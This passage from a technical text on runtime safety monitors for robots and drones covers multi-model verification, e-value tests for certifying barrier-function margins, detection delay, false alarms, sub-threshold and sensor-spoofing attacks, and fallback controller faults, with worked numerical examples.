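When observations contradict the model, a monitor can switch to another one if engineers have proved safety under several models in advance. Fulton and Platzer developed this idea in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their system starts with a set of models, each with its own proof and runtime checks. At each step it allows only actions that are safe under every model still in the set, and it removes a model once an observation contradicts it.

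Suppose the drone may be carrying a package that adds 15% to its mass. Without wind, it needs 0.50 m to stop from 2 m/s when empty and 0.91 m when loaded. It has to leave 0.91 m while either model could be right. Hovering takes 71% of full thrust when empty and 82% when loaded, so a few seconds of hover can rule out one of the models. If it rules out the loaded model, the drone may fly lower.

The guarantee requires at least one model in the set to be correct. If the drone has both a package and a damaged propeller, observations may contradict both models, in which case neither proof applies.

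### Evidence that stays valid at every step

The runtime checks above treat a single contradiction as decisive. A probabilistic bound allows occasional exceedances, so checking it requires a statistical test. A monitor that repeats an ordinary test at every step will eventually get a false result by chance, as will a test campaign that keeps being extended. The monitor can avoid this problem by using e-values.

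An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It works like the total held by a gambler who starts with one coin and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler ever holds 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. This bound covers the whole sequence of bets, so the monitor can check the total after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

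*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives a simple example. A monitor tests the hypothesis that, at every step, a robot has at least a 10% chance of ending up closer to an obstacle than predicted. The evidence against this hypothesis starts at 1. The monitor multiplies it by 0.55 after each step where the robot ends up closer than predicted and by 1.05 after every other step. If the robot never ends up closer than predicted in the first 62 steps, the evidence passes 20 and the monitor rejects the hypothesis at the 5% significance level.

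A fixed test would need only 29 clean trials. Larger bets can also finish in 29 clean steps, since each one multiplies the evidence by 1.11, but a single error multiplies it by zero and the test can never recover. With the smaller bets, one error requires only about 12 more clean steps. Trakas and colleagues run several bet sizes in parallel and average the results, which keeps Ville's inequality valid.

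### Reducing a safety margin during operation

Trakas and colleagues use e-values to adjust the margin c in a barrier-function filter. The filter requires

*h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state)*

where γ sets how much of h the robot may use up in one step. After each step, the monitor computes the barrier loss, which is the amount by which the actual h fell short of the predicted h, or zero if it didn't. If the model predicts h = 0.10 m and the robot measures 0.07 m, the loss is 0.03 m. As long as the loss is no larger than c, the true h also satisfies the barrier condition.

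The robot starts with a large fallback margin and a list of smaller candidates. For each candidate, the monitor tests the hypothesis that, at every step, the loss exceeds the candidate with probability at least α. When the evidence against this hypothesis reaches 1/δ, the monitor certifies the candidate. A larger candidate always has at least as much evidence as a smaller one, so the chance of any false certificate is at most δ, regardless of the number of candidates.

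A certificate shows only that the risk was below α at some earlier time. In an example with simulated stock prices, the test certified a loss limit of 2.3% on day 725, but the risk of exceeding it later rose above α again. The filter therefore uses a certified margin only if the sum of α and the largest possible increase in risk since the test does not exceed a limit α₀. It picks the smallest margin that qualifies, or the fallback if none does. New tests start at regular intervals so that the certificates don't become too old.

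The proof relies on two assumptions. The first is that the fallback margin is always large enough and some command always satisfies it. The second is that the designers know a limit on how quickly the risk can rise as the robot's state, its commands and the disturbance change. If both hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk stays at or below α₀ at every step.

The researchers simulated a wheeled robot in a maze, with 200 runs per method. The table shows results for α₀ = 30%, α = 25% and δ = 20%. Quantile tracking, one of the comparison methods, raises the margin after each exceedance and lowers it otherwise, so that the share of exceedances approaches 30% over time.

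| Method | Average margin (share of fallback) | Mission time | Steps that violated the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk passed 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback margin only | 100% | 54.4 s | 0% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| E-values, simple risk limit | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
| E-values, detailed risk limit | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |

The results agree with the theorem. The e-value method kept the risk below its limit in every run, while quantile tracking often exceeded it. But the margin shrank substantially only when the designers supplied a detailed bound on the rise in risk, based on the shapes of nearby obstacles and the assumption that the disturbance was equally likely to point in any direction. With the simplest bound, the robot gained almost nothing. On a real machine, someone would have to justify the information behind the detailed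 bound.

The guarantee is also weak over a whole mission, because it allows a 30% risk at each step. With these settings, the paper's upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set at any time during a run reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds, while a mission takes more than 50 seconds. A lower α₀ would give a stronger guarantee but would make small margins harder to certify.

### Detection delay

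Delay is more serious in an alarm than in a decision to reduce a margin, because a late alarm can destroy the machine while a late reduction only lowers performance. The time available for an alarm is the distance left before braking must begin, divided by the speed. Suppose the mismatch rises to 2.5 m/s² while the drone is at 2.0 m and descending at 2 m/s. The drone needs 1.33 m to stop, so the monitor has 0.33 seconds to raise the alarm. If the mismatch rises when the drone is at 1.6 m, the monitor has only 0.13 seconds, which is too short if it averages its measurements over 0.2 seconds. Limiting the descent to 1 m/s would give it 1.27 seconds from 1.6 m.

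A monitor can detect some errors too late for the controller to respond. The drone that was 15% too heavy exceeded its error bound at full thrust but not in hover, so a monitor would detect the error only when the drone braked, too late to stop. Briefly applying full thrust at a safe height before each descent would reveal the error in time.

### False alarms

Suppose the true mismatch is a harmless 1.2 m/s², the monitor takes five independent readings a second, and their errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². With an alarm threshold of 1.5 m/s², a false alarm occurs about every two and a half minutes. If the monitor requires two high readings in a row, false alarms occur about every 30 hours, but the alarm comes 0.2 seconds later. At 2 m/s, the drone descends another 40 cm in that time.

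E-values can also limit false alarms if the monitor bets against the assumption instead of for it. To test the hypothesis that the mismatch exceeds its bound in at most 1% of steps, the monitor can multiply the evidence by 10.9 after each exceedance and by 0.9 after each normal step. Two exceedances in quick succession at the start of a flight raise the evidence above 20. After 100 normal steps, however, it takes six exceedances in a row to do so. Restarting the test regularly solves this problem, but each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. Trakas and colleagues cite methods that adapt e-values to detecting changes.

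### Attacks below the threshold

An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can keep pushes just below it. Pushes within the mismatch bound are harmless because the proof covers them. But if the designers raise the threshold to 1.6 m/s² to reduce false alarms without changing the safe set, the drone needs 0.83 m to stop instead of 0.80 m under a steady push just below the threshold. The designers should compute the safe set from the largest push that the monitor can miss.

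False sensor readings are more dangerous because the monitor uses the same readings as the controller. Suppose an attacker makes the altimeter's error grow by 1 cm per second. The apparent speed is then wrong by only 0.01 m/s, which is within the sensor noise, and the apparent acceleration doesn't change. After 20 seconds the altimeter reads 20 cm too high. The drone starts to brake at a true height of 0.60 m and, under the worst allowed mismatch, hits the ground at 1.0 m/s. Detecting this attack requires an independent measurement of height.

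An attacker can also exploit a monitor that relaxes its margin by waiting until the monitor has certified a small margin and then applying a large disturbance. Trakas and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes a known limit on how quickly the risk can rise, which a deliberate attack may exceed.

### When the fallback has the same fault

After an alarm, the machine depends on its fallback controller, which often comes from the same model that the alarm has shown to be wrong. Fisac and colleagues' system computes the safest command from the model and bound that the monitor has flagged as unreliable. This does little harm for a drone above the floor, since full thrust is the best command however strong the downward push is.

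On other machines the model's error can reverse the correct command. This happened to the simulated race car whose filter steered it into the wall, and a fallback based on the same equations would have done the same. The highway monitor's backup also relies on the proof's assumption about how hard the car can brake, which is false on ice. The maze robot has no candidate above the fallback margin, so it has nothing safer to switch to if that margin is too small.

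Testers should therefore test the fallback separately, by triggering it on purpose when the mismatch exceeds the bound. For the drone, this means setting a mismatch of 2.0 or 2.5 m/s², forcing an alarm at several heights above a virtual floor, and recording the lowest height from which the drone still stops before reaching the floor.
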